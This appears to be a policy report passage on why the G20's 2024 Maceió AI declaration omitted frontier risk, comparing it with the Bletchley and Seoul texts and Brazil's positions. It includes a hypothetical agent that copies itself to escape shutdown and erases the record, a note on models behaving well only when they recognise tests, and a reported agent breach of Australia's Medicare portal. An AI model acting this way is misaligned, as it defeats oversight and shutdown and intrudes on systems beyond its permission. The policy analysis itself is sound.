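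The Bletchley Declaration is much less one-sided. It mentions all four of the harms that the ministers named at Maceió, and it welcomes "development-orientated approaches" that could help developing countries build AI capacity and close the development gap. That passage is a single sentence with no funding attached, and a critic from the Global South could fairly call it a token gesture. The Maceió declaration doesn't mention frontier risk at all.

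### What "safe, secure and trustworthy" covers

The Maceió declaration covers frontier risk, if at all, through two very general expressions. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" appears six times, three of them in annex 4 and one in the title of a UN resolution. "Risk-based" appears once, in paragraph 19. The ministers also promise to "mitigate" the risks of AI and reaffirm the G20's 2019 principle on robustness, security and safety, but neither is more specific about which risks count.

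*The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note from the American Society of International Law, traces the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" to President Biden's executive order on AI, issued two days before the Bletchley summit. The phrase was originally attached to a concrete duty, because the order required developers of powerful AI systems, the same kind of company that Bletchley was about, to share their safety test results with the US government.

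The United States then took the phrase to the United Nations. In its resolution of March 2024, the UN General Assembly defined safe, secure and trustworthy systems as ones that are:

- human-centric;
- reliable;
- explainable;
- ethical;
- inclusive;
- respectful of human rights and international law;
- protective of privacy;
- oriented towards sustainable development;
- responsible.

The definition covers only non-military AI. It gives no separate meaning to "safe" or "secure", and no item on the list is about what a system could do if someone misused it.

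The rest of the resolution is better on this point. Its preamble mentions accidents and "threats from malicious actors", and the resolution also calls for testing and incident reporting and encourages sharing information about the risks of AI systems, including "advanced" ones. The ministers at Maceió repeated none of this, though they came close in paragraph 20. The resolution mentions avoiding "discriminatory or biased applications and outcomes" in a call for common standards for "training and testing" AI. Paragraph 20 uses the same words about bias but ties them to representative datasets and omits testing.

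American officials clearly thought the phrase included the worst dangers. The US representative spoke of "existential challenges" from AI when introducing the resolution, according to a United Nations record of the meeting. Vice President Kamala Harris, welcoming its adoption, spoke of risks ranging from "catastrophic risks to all of humanity" to bias against individuals.

An American diplomat could reasonably sign paragraph 17 believing it covered catastrophic risk, while a colleague from another country could just as reasonably think it meant privacy and discrimination. This ambiguity makes the phrase useful in a negotiation, but readers can learn almost nothing from it about what governments have promised. The phrase has also remained in use after the executive order it came from ceased to be in force.

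"Risk-based" is a clearer term. A risk-based policy puts stricter rules on more dangerous uses of AI. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans a few uses outright and sets obligations for others according to risk.

The term "risk-based" describes how to treat risks once a government has identified them, but it doesn't specify which risks to consider. Under a risk-based policy, a government that considers AI-assisted bioweapons a serious threat would have to regulate them, while one that considers them science fiction could ignore them and still keep its promise. The governments at Bletchley also promised "risk-based policies" and also let each country classify risks according to its own circumstances, but they named the risks first and promised the policies "in light of such risks".

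### A biased credit model, a pathogen and an agent that escapes

Three invented systems show how much this matters in practice.

Suppose a bank in Recife uses a model that rejects applicants from poor neighbourhoods more often than their repayment records justify. The Maceió declaration deals with this well. In paragraph 20 the ministers want to avoid discriminatory outcomes from all kinds of AI, and annex 4 mentions consumer protection. The model also doesn't meet the UN's definition, because it is neither inclusive nor respectful of human rights.

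The Bletchley Declaration is the weaker text in this case. It recognises that fairness and bias mitigation need attention, but a credit model is far from the frontier, so the declaration's special responsibility for developers does not apply. Many more people have probably had trouble with a credit model than with either of the other two systems.

A general-purpose model that guides a beginner through growing a dangerous virus, correcting mistakes along the way, is obviously unsafe in the ordinary sense of the word, but it meets several of the criteria in the UN's definition. It is reliable because its instructions work, it can explain each step, and it keeps the user's questions private. If it is as helpful in Portuguese as in English, it is also inclusive in at least one sense. The argument against it depends on the terms "ethical" and "responsible", which are the vaguest on the list, and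 on the requirement to respect international law.

The Bletchley signatories addressed this case directly. They named biotechnology and misuse, and they made developers responsible for testing. Something close to the example happened in 2025, when several companies released models with extra safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues report, company tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It was hard to judge how much practical obstacles, such as getting the materials, would still hold novices back. The companies were doing more or less what the Bletchley signatories had asked for, whereas the Maceió declaration gave them no reason to run such tests.

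In paragraph 21 of the Maceió declaration, the ministers favour open-source technologies but don't mention two drawbacks that Bengio and colleagues point out: developers can't recall a model once anyone can download it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

Finally, suppose an AI agent that maintains a company's servers finds a message saying that staff will shut it down. It copies itself to a rented machine and deletes the record of the copying. The ministers ask for human oversight in paragraph 15, but only for AI in information ecosystems, which doesn't include this agent.

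The UN resolution doesn't help much either. It promotes human oversight of automated decisions that affect users, for instance by letting a person review them. That would help someone whose bank has refused a loan, but not engineers trying to find a copy of the agent. Saying that such an agent is not "reliable" or "human-centric" would be an accurate but odd way to describe what had gone wrong.

At Bletchley the governments at least named the problem, calling it "issues of control". But their main remedy was testing, which is weakest against this problem because an agent that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will pass. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to tell tests apart from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed. Based on evidence up to the end of 2025, they judged that AI systems could not yet escape human control in a lasting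 way but were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously.

A "risk-based" policy would cover the credit model almost anywhere, because few governments deny that discrimination in lending exists. Whether it covered the other two systems would depend on what each government believed about their risks.

### Brazil's absence from the Seoul statement

Brazil's own record on frontier risk is mixed. At the Brasília seminar in April 2024, five months after Bletchley, the subject hardly came up. The G20 summary of the event mentions existential risks once, in a complaint that proposals for regulating AI usually take a partial view and deal with "existential risks, human autonomy, or other ethical issues" separately. It calls for developing countries to join the debate and for a "more positive approach" that deals with access and the distribution of capabilities. The summary therefore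 treats existential risk as one of several topics that were crowding out others, and doesn't discuss whether the risk is real.

It also mentions misuse, for instance by listing "use of AI by terrorist groups" among the dangers. The ministers did not include that item in their text.

The follow-up to Bletchley, held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced two political texts that are easy to confuse. On the first day, ten countries and the European Union agreed on a leaders' declaration (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). On the second day, 27 countries and the European Union adopted a ministerial statement (AI Seoul Summit, *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*, 2024).

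The ministerial statement is considerably more specific than the Bletchley Declaration. Its signatories recognised two kinds of "severe risks":

- a model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons;
- a model could "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying itself without permission.

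These risks closely resemble those of the pathogen model and the escaping agent. The governments planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. They also wanted their AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test AI models, to share good practice and help set guidelines for testing.

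The Seoul text also uses the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" several times. It describes bioweapons and loss of control at length as well, so the signatories evidently didn't think the phrase was enough to cover those risks.

Fourteen of the G20's 19 countries signed. Brazil, China and Ireland were the only countries that had endorsed Bletchley but did not sign, though Ireland is a member of the European Union, which did. Chile signed, as did Mexico, which had not been at Bletchley, so a general Latin American reluctance doesn't explain Brazil's absence.

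Brazil may not have attended the ministers' sessions in Seoul. It is not among the 19 governments listed in the official report by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024). The ministry calls these the "main participants", but the list is probably complete, because adding the European Commission and the United Nations gives 21 delegations, the same number as in Asia Business Daily's *"Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*.

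That still doesn't explain the missing signature, because Chile and Mexico are not on the Japanese list either, yet they adopted the statement. A country that misses a summit can also join its declaration later, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the meeting.

Brazil's missing signature on the Seoul statement is weak evidence of what it thought about catastrophic risk, because no explanation from Brazil or the two hosts, Britain and South Korea, appears to be public. Brazil could have objected to the text. China took part in the talks in person, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but did not sign, so a government could accept Bletchley's general warning and still object to Seoul's thresholds. But much of the statement would have suited Brazil. Inclusivity is one of its three themes, with promises to bridge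 digital divides, do joint research with developing countries and reflect more languages and cultures in AI. It is just as possible that officials in Brasília never got around to approving it.

The timing is more informative. Brazil gave the other G20 members its first draft on AI about three weeks after Seoul. By then, 14 of them had accepted wording on severe risks in a public text that also dealt with inequality.

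### Brazil's experts on the International AI Safety Report

Brazil took part in the scientific work that began at Bletchley. The governments at the summit commissioned an international review of the evidence on advanced AI, and each could nominate an expert to advise on it. Brazil's science ministry, which also led the country's AI work in the G20, nominated André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho, a computer scientist at the University of São Paulo, according to Jornal da USP's *USP professor participates in international report on safety in artificial intelligence* (2025).

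The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), published in the same month as the Seoul summit, lists Carvalho as Brazil's panel member. Brazil kept its seat after its G20 presidency ended. The UK Government's notice on the panel's membership, *International AI Safety Report*, still listed Carvalho in July 2025, and Brazil was among the countries with nominees for the 2026 edition.

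His views were close to those of the Bletchley signatories. A week before the Seoul statement, Agência FAPESP's *World experts create document on AI capabilities and risks* (2024) reported that he said the work was urgent because nobody could yet predict the consequences of misuse, or of AI more intelligent than human beings. He later compared AI safety to the control of viruses, telling Jornal da USP that if one country takes no effective precautions, the threat can spread to all the others.

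This argument gives developing countries a reason of their own to care about frontier risk, even if they build no frontier models, because a virus made with the help of an American model would spread beyond the United States.

A seat on the panel does not establish a government's position, though, because the panel gives technical feedback and the review makes no policy recommendations and does not represent the views of the governments that support it. Members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries. If Carvalho did so at the science ministry in 2024, the AI paragraphs that the ministry helped to write do not reflect it.

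Another Brazilian, Teresa Ludermir of the Federal University of Pernambuco, is a senior adviser to the review and also belongs to the UN's new scientific panel on AI, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. The 2025 edition of the safety review covered bias, privacy and environmental damage as well as catastrophic risk. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues dropped those three topics to concentrate on frontier risks, partly to complement the UN panel's work. The 2026 edition is therefore nearly the opposite of the Maceió declaration in scope, since it covers the severe risks and omits most of Brazil's concerns.

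*An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil*, from the Rio de Janeiro think tank CEBRI, proposes a single national body to work on both AI safety and the opportunities AI offers. The institute would have independent governance, carry out research and cooperate with other countries' safety institutes.

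## Why frontier risk was left out, and whether it should have been

Nobody who negotiated the Maceió declaration appears to have publicly explained why it does not mention frontier risk. Sixteen of the G20's 21 members had endorsed a warning about that risk at Bletchley ten months earlier. Several explanations are plausible, and each starts from a documented fact, but connecting that fact to the omission requires inference because Brazil's earlier drafts do not appear to be public.

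### The mandate and the older texts

The working group deals with the digital economy, so officials may have thought that engineered viruses and runaway AI agents were another body's responsibility. Under the terms of reference that the G20 (2021) agreed in Italy, the group shares information and views on how digital technology can support growth, "while mitigating the challenges and risks of digitalisation".

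The claim that this mandate kept frontier risk out is a weak inference. Mitigating risks is part of the group's job, and its list of tasks is explicitly open-ended. The group also produced five paragraphs on disinformation and hate speech, which are no more economic issues than a cyberattack on a bank is. The instruction in its terms to avoid duplicating work "in other G20 bodies" did not cover the AI safety summits, which were not G20 bodies. The terms also require a review every three years, and 2024 was a review year. If the mandate had been the obstacle, the ministers could have changed it then, but they simply renewed it.

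Drafting habit is a better explanation. Paragraphs 17 and 18 clearly rest on older texts, and apart from the two UN resolutions, every text the ministers invoked there predates the Bletchley summit. An official who started from the G20's 2019 principles and the New Delhi declaration would have found no sentence on frontier models to copy. It is again an inference that the topic dropped out by default, though it fits how G20 texts are usually drafted. Habit can't be the whole explanation, because a presidency can add a new subject, as Brazil did with information integrity.

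### Who had to agree

Every member had to accept every sentence, and five of the 21 members (Argentina, Mexico, Russia, South Africa and the African Union) had not attended the Bletchley summit. These facts are documented, but it is an inference that at least one member would have blocked a reference to the Bletchley Declaration.

In the AI paragraphs, the ministers cite only texts from the G20, UNESCO and the United Nations. They leave out the Bletchley Declaration, the Council of Europe's AI treaty of May 2024 and the G7's Hiroshima process, which has a code of conduct for AI developers. They may have had an unwritten rule to cite only texts that everyone had taken part in, which would explain all three omissions.

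The omission of frontier risk itself is harder to explain, because the ministers could have warned about misuse or loss of control without naming Bletchley. They could have used the language on malicious actors, testing and incident reporting from the US-led UN resolution, which no G20 country had blocked six months earlier. Mexico had since gone further and signed the Seoul statement on severe risks.

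There was certainly some friction over AI. According to a policy brief published by T20 Brasil, the G20's think tank group, the debate had made little progress, starting with a lack of consensus on how to approach global regulation. The disagreements Mielli mentioned involved China and the United States, but both countries had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and they could have disagreed about regulation without disagreeing about bioweapons.

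### Safety as another forum's job

Governments may also have thought that other forums were already dealing with frontier safety. Radu (2024), in *The G20 and Global AI Governance*, described something like this division of labour two months before Maceió. She discussed the Bletchley and Seoul summits as the "high-risk AI front", while her recommendations for the G20 covered other topics, such as transparency, remedies for people harmed by AI, technical standards and children's rights. She also wanted the G20 to cut unnecessary duplication between forums.

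Brazil already had Carvalho on the advisory panel of the international safety review, as Agência FAPESP reported. Brazilian officials could have concluded that the subject was being handled well, but this too is an inference, since they seem to have made no statement saying so.

Brazil did not sign the Seoul statement, so if it was leaving safety to the summits, it was not doing everything it could there. It also prefers the United Nations to meetings that one country convenes. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Foreign Minister Mauro Vieira called for an inclusive process with UN involvement and proper representation of developing countries, according to O Mundo Diplomático. That preference gave Brazil a reason to raise frontier risk in the G20, where India, South Africa and the African Union also had a say.

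### What Brazilian officials worried about

The best-supported explanation is that Brazil ranked other risks higher. According to G20 Brasil, Mielli acknowledged in Maceió that AI "potentially brings many risks", but the ones she then named all concerned bias and existing vulnerabilities. Brant said that disinformation had affected the entire world and destabilised economies. The G20's summary of the Brasília seminar had also included a call for a more positive approach to governance.

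The ranking seems to have lasted. Vieira warned in Paris that AI could have serious consequences for democracies if a few actors held it without controls. President Lula told the 2026 AI summit in India that when few control algorithms and infrastructure, "we are not talking about innovation, but about domination", according to Tech Policy Press' *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit*. Both men were worried about who controls AI, while people who study frontier risk also worry about whether anyone will control it.

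The officials' ranking is documented, and it probably shaped the text, since Brazil chose the theme and wrote the first draft. But it doesn't explain why none of the fourteen G20 countries that had signed the Seoul statement in May got a sentence on severe risks into the Maceió text. They may have tried, or they may have already had what they wanted from Seoul and seen no reason to spend effort on it again.

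The most likely explanation is that Brazil built on older texts and added the risks it cared about, and no other member insisted on including frontier risk.

### The case for leaving it out

How the omission came about doesn't settle whether it was a mistake. The argument in its favour goes roughly like this:

1. Governments have limited attention to give to AI.
2. Rich countries set the agenda on frontier risk.
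3. AI's present harms fall on poor people now.
4. A forum concerned with development should therefore put distribution first.

Ministers met for a day and officials had only a few rounds of talks, so attention was limited. Radu writes that apocalyptic scenarios "often overshadow more immediate and practical issues". CEBRI's report on an institute for Brazil cites a similar criticism of the first AI safety institutes, that they reduced safety to existential threats and drew attention away from other policy problems. Both claims are about the whole debate, and neither comes with figures. At Maceió, the ministers had seven paragraphs on AI and used one to describe a seminar, so it is hard to see what a sentence on frontier risk would have crowded out.

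A defender of the omission could reply that negotiating time is scarcer than space in the document. Delegates can agree on a sentence about a seminar in five minutes, but one about catastrophic risk might have taken days, started an argument about whose models are dangerous, and used up goodwill that Brazil needed for its paragraph on compute and technology transfer. It could also have led to more meetings and reports, which a ministry with a handful of AI specialists would struggle to follow. This is a serious objection to new language, but a much weaker one to repeating words that every G20 country had already let through at the UN.

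The claim that rich countries set the agenda is mostly true. Britain called the Bletchley summit, and the eight first-wave safety institutes that CEBRI profiles belong to Britain, the United States, Singapore, Canada, Japan, France, the European Union and South Korea. But Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The wealth of those who warn of a danger also has no bearing on whether it is real.

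Probably the best argument for the omission is that frontier risk may affect the remedy for inequality. Paragraph 21 counts on open-source technology to help developing countries catch up, but governments that fear misuse may want to restrict open models. If safety rules made those models scarcer, poorer countries would lose access for the sake of everyone's safety, and they would have had little say in the decision. That is an odd reason to leave frontier risk out, though, because a country that could lose from other countries' safety rules needs to help write them, and Brazil was in charge of the draft in 2024.

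A family that can't get a loan because of a biased model is harmed today, and people with little money are usually in the worst position to contest such a decision. But the ministers also included possible future harms. In paragraph 21, they noted a "potential risk" that AI would widen digital divides.

The size of a harm matters as well as its timing. Suppose AI adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an epidemic that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is high, at 10,000 deaths a year, even though the epidemic probably won't happen in any given year. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is 10 deaths a year, and a health ministry would do better to spend its money on mosquito nets. These numbers are invented, and in 2024 nobody had good estimates. Much of the dispute about frontier risk is over which case is closer to the truth.

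Defenders of the omission can say that a government should not give up action on known harms to address a risk that nobody can estimate. Critics can answer that this uncertainty is a reason to test the models, as the governments at Bletchley had asked. The critics have the better argument on this point, because developers would bear most of the cost of testing, and it would take nothing away from a programme against bias.

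Even if all three premises are right, they justify giving distribution priority over frontier risk, but not leaving frontier risk out altogether. A fair objection is that a token sentence is worse than none because it lets governments pretend they have dealt with a subject. The Bletchley Declaration's one sentence on development, for example, did little for people without electricity. But the Maceió declaration contains many such sentences, and Brazil defended them as a basis for later work.

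### The case for including it

The opposing argument starts from the same concern for poorer countries and builds on Carvalho's point that threats from AI can cross borders. Poorer countries have fewer hospital beds, fewer security engineers and less money for recovery. The people who gain least from AI could therefore lose most in a catastrophe. If that is right, a declaration about AI and inequality is a natural place to mention that risk.

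*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. The research project, at the Geneva Graduate Institute, surveyed and interviewed experts and used Latin America as its main case. The experts rarely described catastrophic risks in isolation, and most often linked them to weak and slow governance and to a lack of control and democratic decision-making. In Latin America, the project found scarce resources, fragmented institutions, dependence on foreign technology firms and no regional framework for AI. Brazil had complained about several of these problems in 2024, but as causes of inequality.

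The project is weaker evidence than it may look because it reports what experts believe, not how often disasters happen or whom they hurt. It also uses "catastrophic" more broadly than the Bletchley signatories did, to include large-scale disinformation and socioeconomic disruption. The experts ranked military uses of AI as the most severe risk. The findings therefore don't show that a chatbot will ever help anyone make a virus.

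There are also two good objections to the argument itself. One is that poor countries can be less exposed. Where only a third of people are online and most payments are in cash, a cyberattack has less to disrupt. This objection doesn't apply to epidemics, and it weakens as countries get connected, which the ministers wanted.

The other objection is that general measures protect poor countries best. Laboratories, clinics and backup power help in any epidemic, whether or not AI contributed to it, and a sentence in a declaration provides none of them. But a poor country can't test an American or Chinese model before its release, or make the developer do so. Only the governments where the developers are based can require that. The G20 is one of the few places where ministers from Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia negotiate a common text with those governments, so a request for testing would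 at least reach the governments that can require it.

### The Medicare breach

A 2026 incident tests both arguments. In June an AI agent from OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

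People who would put distribution first can point out that this was a small harm in a rich country, nothing like the epidemics and mass attacks that the word "catastrophic" brings to mind. It gives a minister from a country with few working clinics no reason to change priorities. But the agent got into a system that a government runs for its citizens, which counts against the idea that control over AI agents is a distraction from present problems. The Bletchley Declaration at least names this kind of danger, while the Maceió declaration's demand for human oversight does not cover such an agent.

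The breach gives some support to people who would have included frontier risk, because it crossed a border, from an American company to an Australian public service. But its effects were minor, so it can't show that a catastrophe is likely or that poor countries would suffer most in one.

The case is better evidence about who finds out what an AI agent has done. Whoever runs the agent is much better placed to know than a government on the other side of the world. Australia is wealthy, well connected and a close ally of the United States, and it still took about three months to hear. A country with fewer specialists and less influence over American companies could easily have waited longer or never heard at all. That is a guess from a single case, but it describes an inequality that fits Brazil's agenda very well, in which a few companies know what their systems are doing and the governments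 affected depend on being told.

The breach also suggests that the wording of declarations matters little. Australia had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul statement and the Maceió declaration, but none of them obliges a company to tell a government that an agent has broken into its systems. Australia would probably not have learned of the breach any sooner if the ministers at Maceió had copied the word "catastrophic" from Bletchley.

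A sentence on incident reporting would have been closer to what Australia needed. Nobody in 2024 could have foreseen this breach, but the UN resolution that the ministers acknowledged in paragraph 18 already included the idea. Ebner and colleagues found that incident reporting, capacity building and shared lists of risks were among the most feasible forms of near-term cooperation, because governments can do them without revealing sensitive technical details or sharing compute. Capacity building was already the centre of Brazil's AI agenda, and a call for developers to report serious incidents promptly to the countries affected would have fitted beside it. Delegates could have accepted that call without agreeing on whether AI might cause a catastrophe.

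### Civil society, unions and scientists

Some of the G20's own side groups covered both safety and inequality in one text. In the São Luís Declaration of September 2024, T20 Brasil and the groups for civil society (C20), labour (L20) and women (W20) listed the Bletchley Declaration among the international efforts with which they wanted to align their own, alongside the UNESCO recommendation and the UN resolution, which the ministers also cited. The groups' appeal came too late to change the ministers' text much, but it shows that a text built on the same older documents could also cite Bletchley.

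The groups also called on developers and deployers to "publicly report the capabilities and limitations of advanced AI models". They wanted independent oversight, external audits, access to data for qualified researchers, and a duty to publish risk assessments for high-risk uses. The ministers' AI section includes none of these proposals.

Most of the São Luís Declaration is about inequality, which it often covers in more detail than the ministers' text does. Besides aid, the groups asked for fair pay for the workers who label training data and for changes to the intellectual property rules that let companies withhold data as trade secrets.

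Their proposal for a scientific panel joins the two agendas most closely. They wanted the G20 to support a body based in the Global South to study "globally significant risks and opportunities of AI", much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate science for governments. Developing countries could then worry about severe risks and still object to rich countries defining them, because one of their own would host the people doing the assessment.

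The São Luís Declaration, however, never mentions catastrophic harm, biological weapons or loss of control, so it is not a Bletchley text with social policy added. It justifies the reporting of capabilities on grounds of transparency, fairness and trust. The groups behind it also did not need approval from Moscow, Beijing or Washington. The declaration shows that the agendas are compatible on paper, but not that the 21 G20 members would have accepted the combination. Still, the same report on what a model can do would help both a researcher looking for racial bias and one checking whether the model gives useful advice on growing viruses.

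The groups joined forces so that their recommendations would carry more weight, according to Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation whose co-director helped lead the think tanks' work on digital policy. Bioni and colleagues later judged that the ministers' declaration reflected the groups' approach "to a certain extent", but they were referring to ideas about fair use of data and overlapping forms of discrimination. In paragraph 25 the ministers took note of "valuable inputs to future work" from six named side groups. The labour group, one of the four behind the São Luís Declaration, was not among them.

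The S20, a group made up of the G20 countries' science academies, was much more direct about loss of control. S20 Brasil's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls it essential to solve the problem of "constraining and aligning" systems that may become, in many senses, more capable than people. It recommends that G20 countries discuss intergovernmental institutions to oversee AI that could operate beyond human control. This goes further than the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories created no such institution and did not promise to discuss one.

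The same statement has a strong section on developing countries, which warns that they "cannot afford to rely solely on AI solutions from abroad" because dependence on foreign technology and large corporations can weaken national security and local businesses. It also calls for investment in local researchers and infrastructure, and for a fair distribution of AI's benefits. An official who wanted to combine Brazil's agenda with frontier safety could have used it almost as a first draft.

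S20 Brasil cautions that the statement is a chair's summary and that not all the academies necessarily share its positions. The statement also barely covers deliberate misuse on a catastrophic scale, and it calls on governments to avoid overregulation. But the ministers noted the efforts of the S20, among other groups, so at least one of their acknowledged advisers was worried about AI that people can't control.

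### A Brazilian institute for safety and opportunities

The combination also appears in a plan for Brazil itself. CEBRI's report, which the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) wrote after the Paris summit, proposes an "AI Safety and Opportunities Institute". The institute would adapt other countries' testing methods, and neither the government nor industry would control it alone. It would advise but not regulate, leaving standards and data protection to the agencies that already handle them.

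The proposal would give AI safety a permanent institution in Brazil, which a declaration could not do. But ITS Rio does not argue for more attention to frontier risk. It describes a growing concern that talk of existential threats overstates the dangers of AI, and presents the shift from safety at the Bletchley summit to opportunity at the Paris summit as a lesson for Brazil. An institute with "opportunities" in its name could end up promoting AI and treating tests as an obstacle. Microsoft paid for part of the report, and an advisory body would burden a company like Microsoft less than a regulator would. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, since most existing institutes also lack regulatory powers.

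Such an institute would help more with some problems than with others. Before a Brazilian ministry bought a model, the institute could test it in Portuguese and against local needs, checking for both bias and dangerous abilities. It might also hear about an incident early through its contacts abroad. But if a foreign company's AI agent broke into Brazil's public health system, the institute could only ask the company what had happened. To require an answer, Brazil would need a law that bound the company or an agreement with the company's home government.

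## A say in AI rules: developing countries in later summit texts

Brazil wanted developing countries to help write the rules for AI as well as share in its benefits. A developing country can get one without the other, since it could receive chips and training from a rich government that settled the rules with a few allies, or help write a rule that brought it no money.

Having a say can mean at least three things. Suppose governments meet to agree on how companies should report AI incidents. Kenya has a seat at the table if its officials can read the drafts and speak. It has an equal vote if its vote counts as much as the United States' does. The United Nations has a leading role if it, rather than Britain, the G20 or a group of companies, calls and runs the meeting.

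A country can take part in a summit without having much influence over it. Brazil attended the Bletchley summit, but Britain convened it and chose frontier safety as its subject. A UN-led process doesn't guarantee equal votes either, since every country has one vote in the General Assembly but five countries have a veto in the Security Council. The G20 decides by consensus, so each member can block a decision, which gives it more power than a single vote would. Countries that aren't members, such as Kenya, don't have that power.

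Supporters of giving more countries a say argue that it would be fairer and would improve the rules, since countries that rely on open models could spot problems with restrictions on those models. The main objection is that votes can't make the leading AI countries comply. If 150 governments outvoted the United States and China on testing, the companies that build frontier models could carry on as before. Brazil might therefore gain more from joining a small meeting with both powers than from being in the majority at a large meeting without them.

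### What Lula asked for

President Lula took the argument to the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, at its June 2024 summit in Italy. He said that digital power was more concentrated than ever, held by a few people and companies based in even fewer countries. He called for "international and intergovernmental" governance of AI in which all states have a seat, Verdélio reported for the state news agency Agência Brasil.

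Lula was asking for developing countries to take part, not for an equal vote. In the remarks that Verdélio quoted, Lula didn't propose an organisation to run the process. "Intergovernmental" was the more pointed word, because it means that states decide and companies at most advise.

By September, Lula wanted the G20 leaders' summit in November to produce a framework for governing AI that reflected the interests of the Global South and forced the United States and China to negotiate, two people familiar with his views told The Japan Times. The sources are unnamed, but the plan fits what Brazil was doing in public.

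The G20 suited only half of that plan. It includes the United States and China, and a framework without them would be close to useless. But it can't give every state a seat, and African countries other than South Africa share a single one through the African Union.

### What the leaders kept, dropped and added in Rio

The G20 (2024) did not adopt the framework Lula wanted. Its Rio de Janeiro Leaders' Declaration covers AI in three paragraphs, 77 to 79, in which the leaders agreed to promote "further discussions on international governance for AI". They also recognised a need to "incorporate the voices of developed and developing countries". This is weaker than giving countries a seat in decision-making, since officials can incorporate a voice by reading a submission. The leaders recognised the UN's role in AI cooperation, but "alongside other existing fora", which gives it no precedence over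 the G7 or the AI safety summits.

The leaders retained most of the general promises from Maceió. They wanted to use AI "for good and for all", share its benefits, build capacity in developing countries and follow existing G20 and UNESCO principles. In paragraph 29, they repeated the ministers' claim that technologies such as AI had "dramatically impacted" the spread of disinformation.

The leaders' AI paragraphs omit most of the specifics, including compute, open-source technology, representative datasets and the two UN resolutions. The leaders kept voluntary technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", but in a paragraph on scientific research. They also dropped the term "risk-based" and promised to seek a "pro-innovation" approach that would limit risks.

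The leaders' declaration covered everything from hunger to the war in Gaza in 85 paragraphs, so the missing detail is weak evidence of a change of mind. The leaders could still have endorsed the Maceió declaration by name, as they did the ministerial declaration on tax, but they never mentioned it.

One of the leaders' two substantive additions was paragraph 78, on work, which the ministers' AI section had not covered. The leaders acknowledged that AI poses risks to workers' rights and well-being, encouraged companies to consult staff before introducing it, and welcomed a plan by labour ministers to write guidelines.

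The leaders' other addition was "appropriate human oversight", which they included in a list of things that governments must address for AI in general. The ministers had asked for oversight only of AI in information ecosystems. As worded, the leaders' text covers an AI agent that copies itself to avoid a shutdown, but it doesn't specify what oversight would involve or who should provide it. Nothing else in the AI paragraphs comes close to frontier risk, and the declaration uses the word "catastrophic" only once, about Gaza.

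### What Brazil signed with other partners

On 19 November, during the Rio summit, Brazil, India and South Africa announced a joint statement, according to ETV Bharat's *India, Brazil, South Africa Emphasise Using Digital Public Infrastruction, AI For Development* (2024). As the G20's current, previous and next chairs, the three formed its "troika". In the G20 Troika's *Declaration on Digital Public Infrastructure, AI and Data for Governance*, they argued that technology could raise growth and reduce inequality "if equitably deployed".

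The three governments wrote that "frontier AI models", a term missing from the Maceió text, would benefit diverse societies only if their training data came from many languages and cultures. They asked for fairness in the governance of digital systems but didn't propose who should govern them. Their statement made a weaker claim to a role in making the rules than one might have expected from three large developing countries, perhaps because its main subject was public digital systems and they also wanted endorsements from other G20 members.

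The stronger claim came in July 2025, when Brazil chaired BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Russia, India, China and South Africa but not the United States or any EU country. At the group's summit in Rio, Lula warned against AI as a "tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires", according to D'Auria in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*. The leaders signed a separate statement on governing AI.

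In that statement, the BRICS leaders called the United Nations "central to global AI governance" and wanted developing countries to have a meaningful "role in decision-making processes" there. This is much more than asking to be heard, though it isn't a demand for equal votes. They also argued that the growing number of AI initiatives could make existing inequalities worse. Staffing is one way this could happen. A large foreign ministry can send specialists to ten forums while a small one has to choose, so each new forum adds to the large one's advantage.

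The statement also contains much of what the ministers had left out at Maceió. The BRICS leaders supported digital sovereignty, fair competition, access to the "critical components" of AI, and independent audits for bias.

The BRICS leaders also included a paragraph calling for a "prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They said they were worried that AGI "concentrated in the hands of a few actors" would deepen inequality and create new kinds of dependence. The governments at Bletchley had worried instead about misuse and loss of control of the most powerful AI.

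The BRICS leaders did address some kinds of misuse. They wanted developers to design systems so that people can detect and prevent fraud, cyberattacks and data manipulation, and wanted humans to keep "ultimate authority and oversight". This is closer to the Bletchley Declaration than anything in the Maceió text, but it doesn't cover biological weapons, tests before release or thresholds for severe risk.

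The statement is also in tension with itself, because its signatories put the UN at the core of AI governance but insisted on each country's right to set its own rules. A government can support both if it wants the UN to host discussions but not to dictate its rules.

### South Africa's year in the chair

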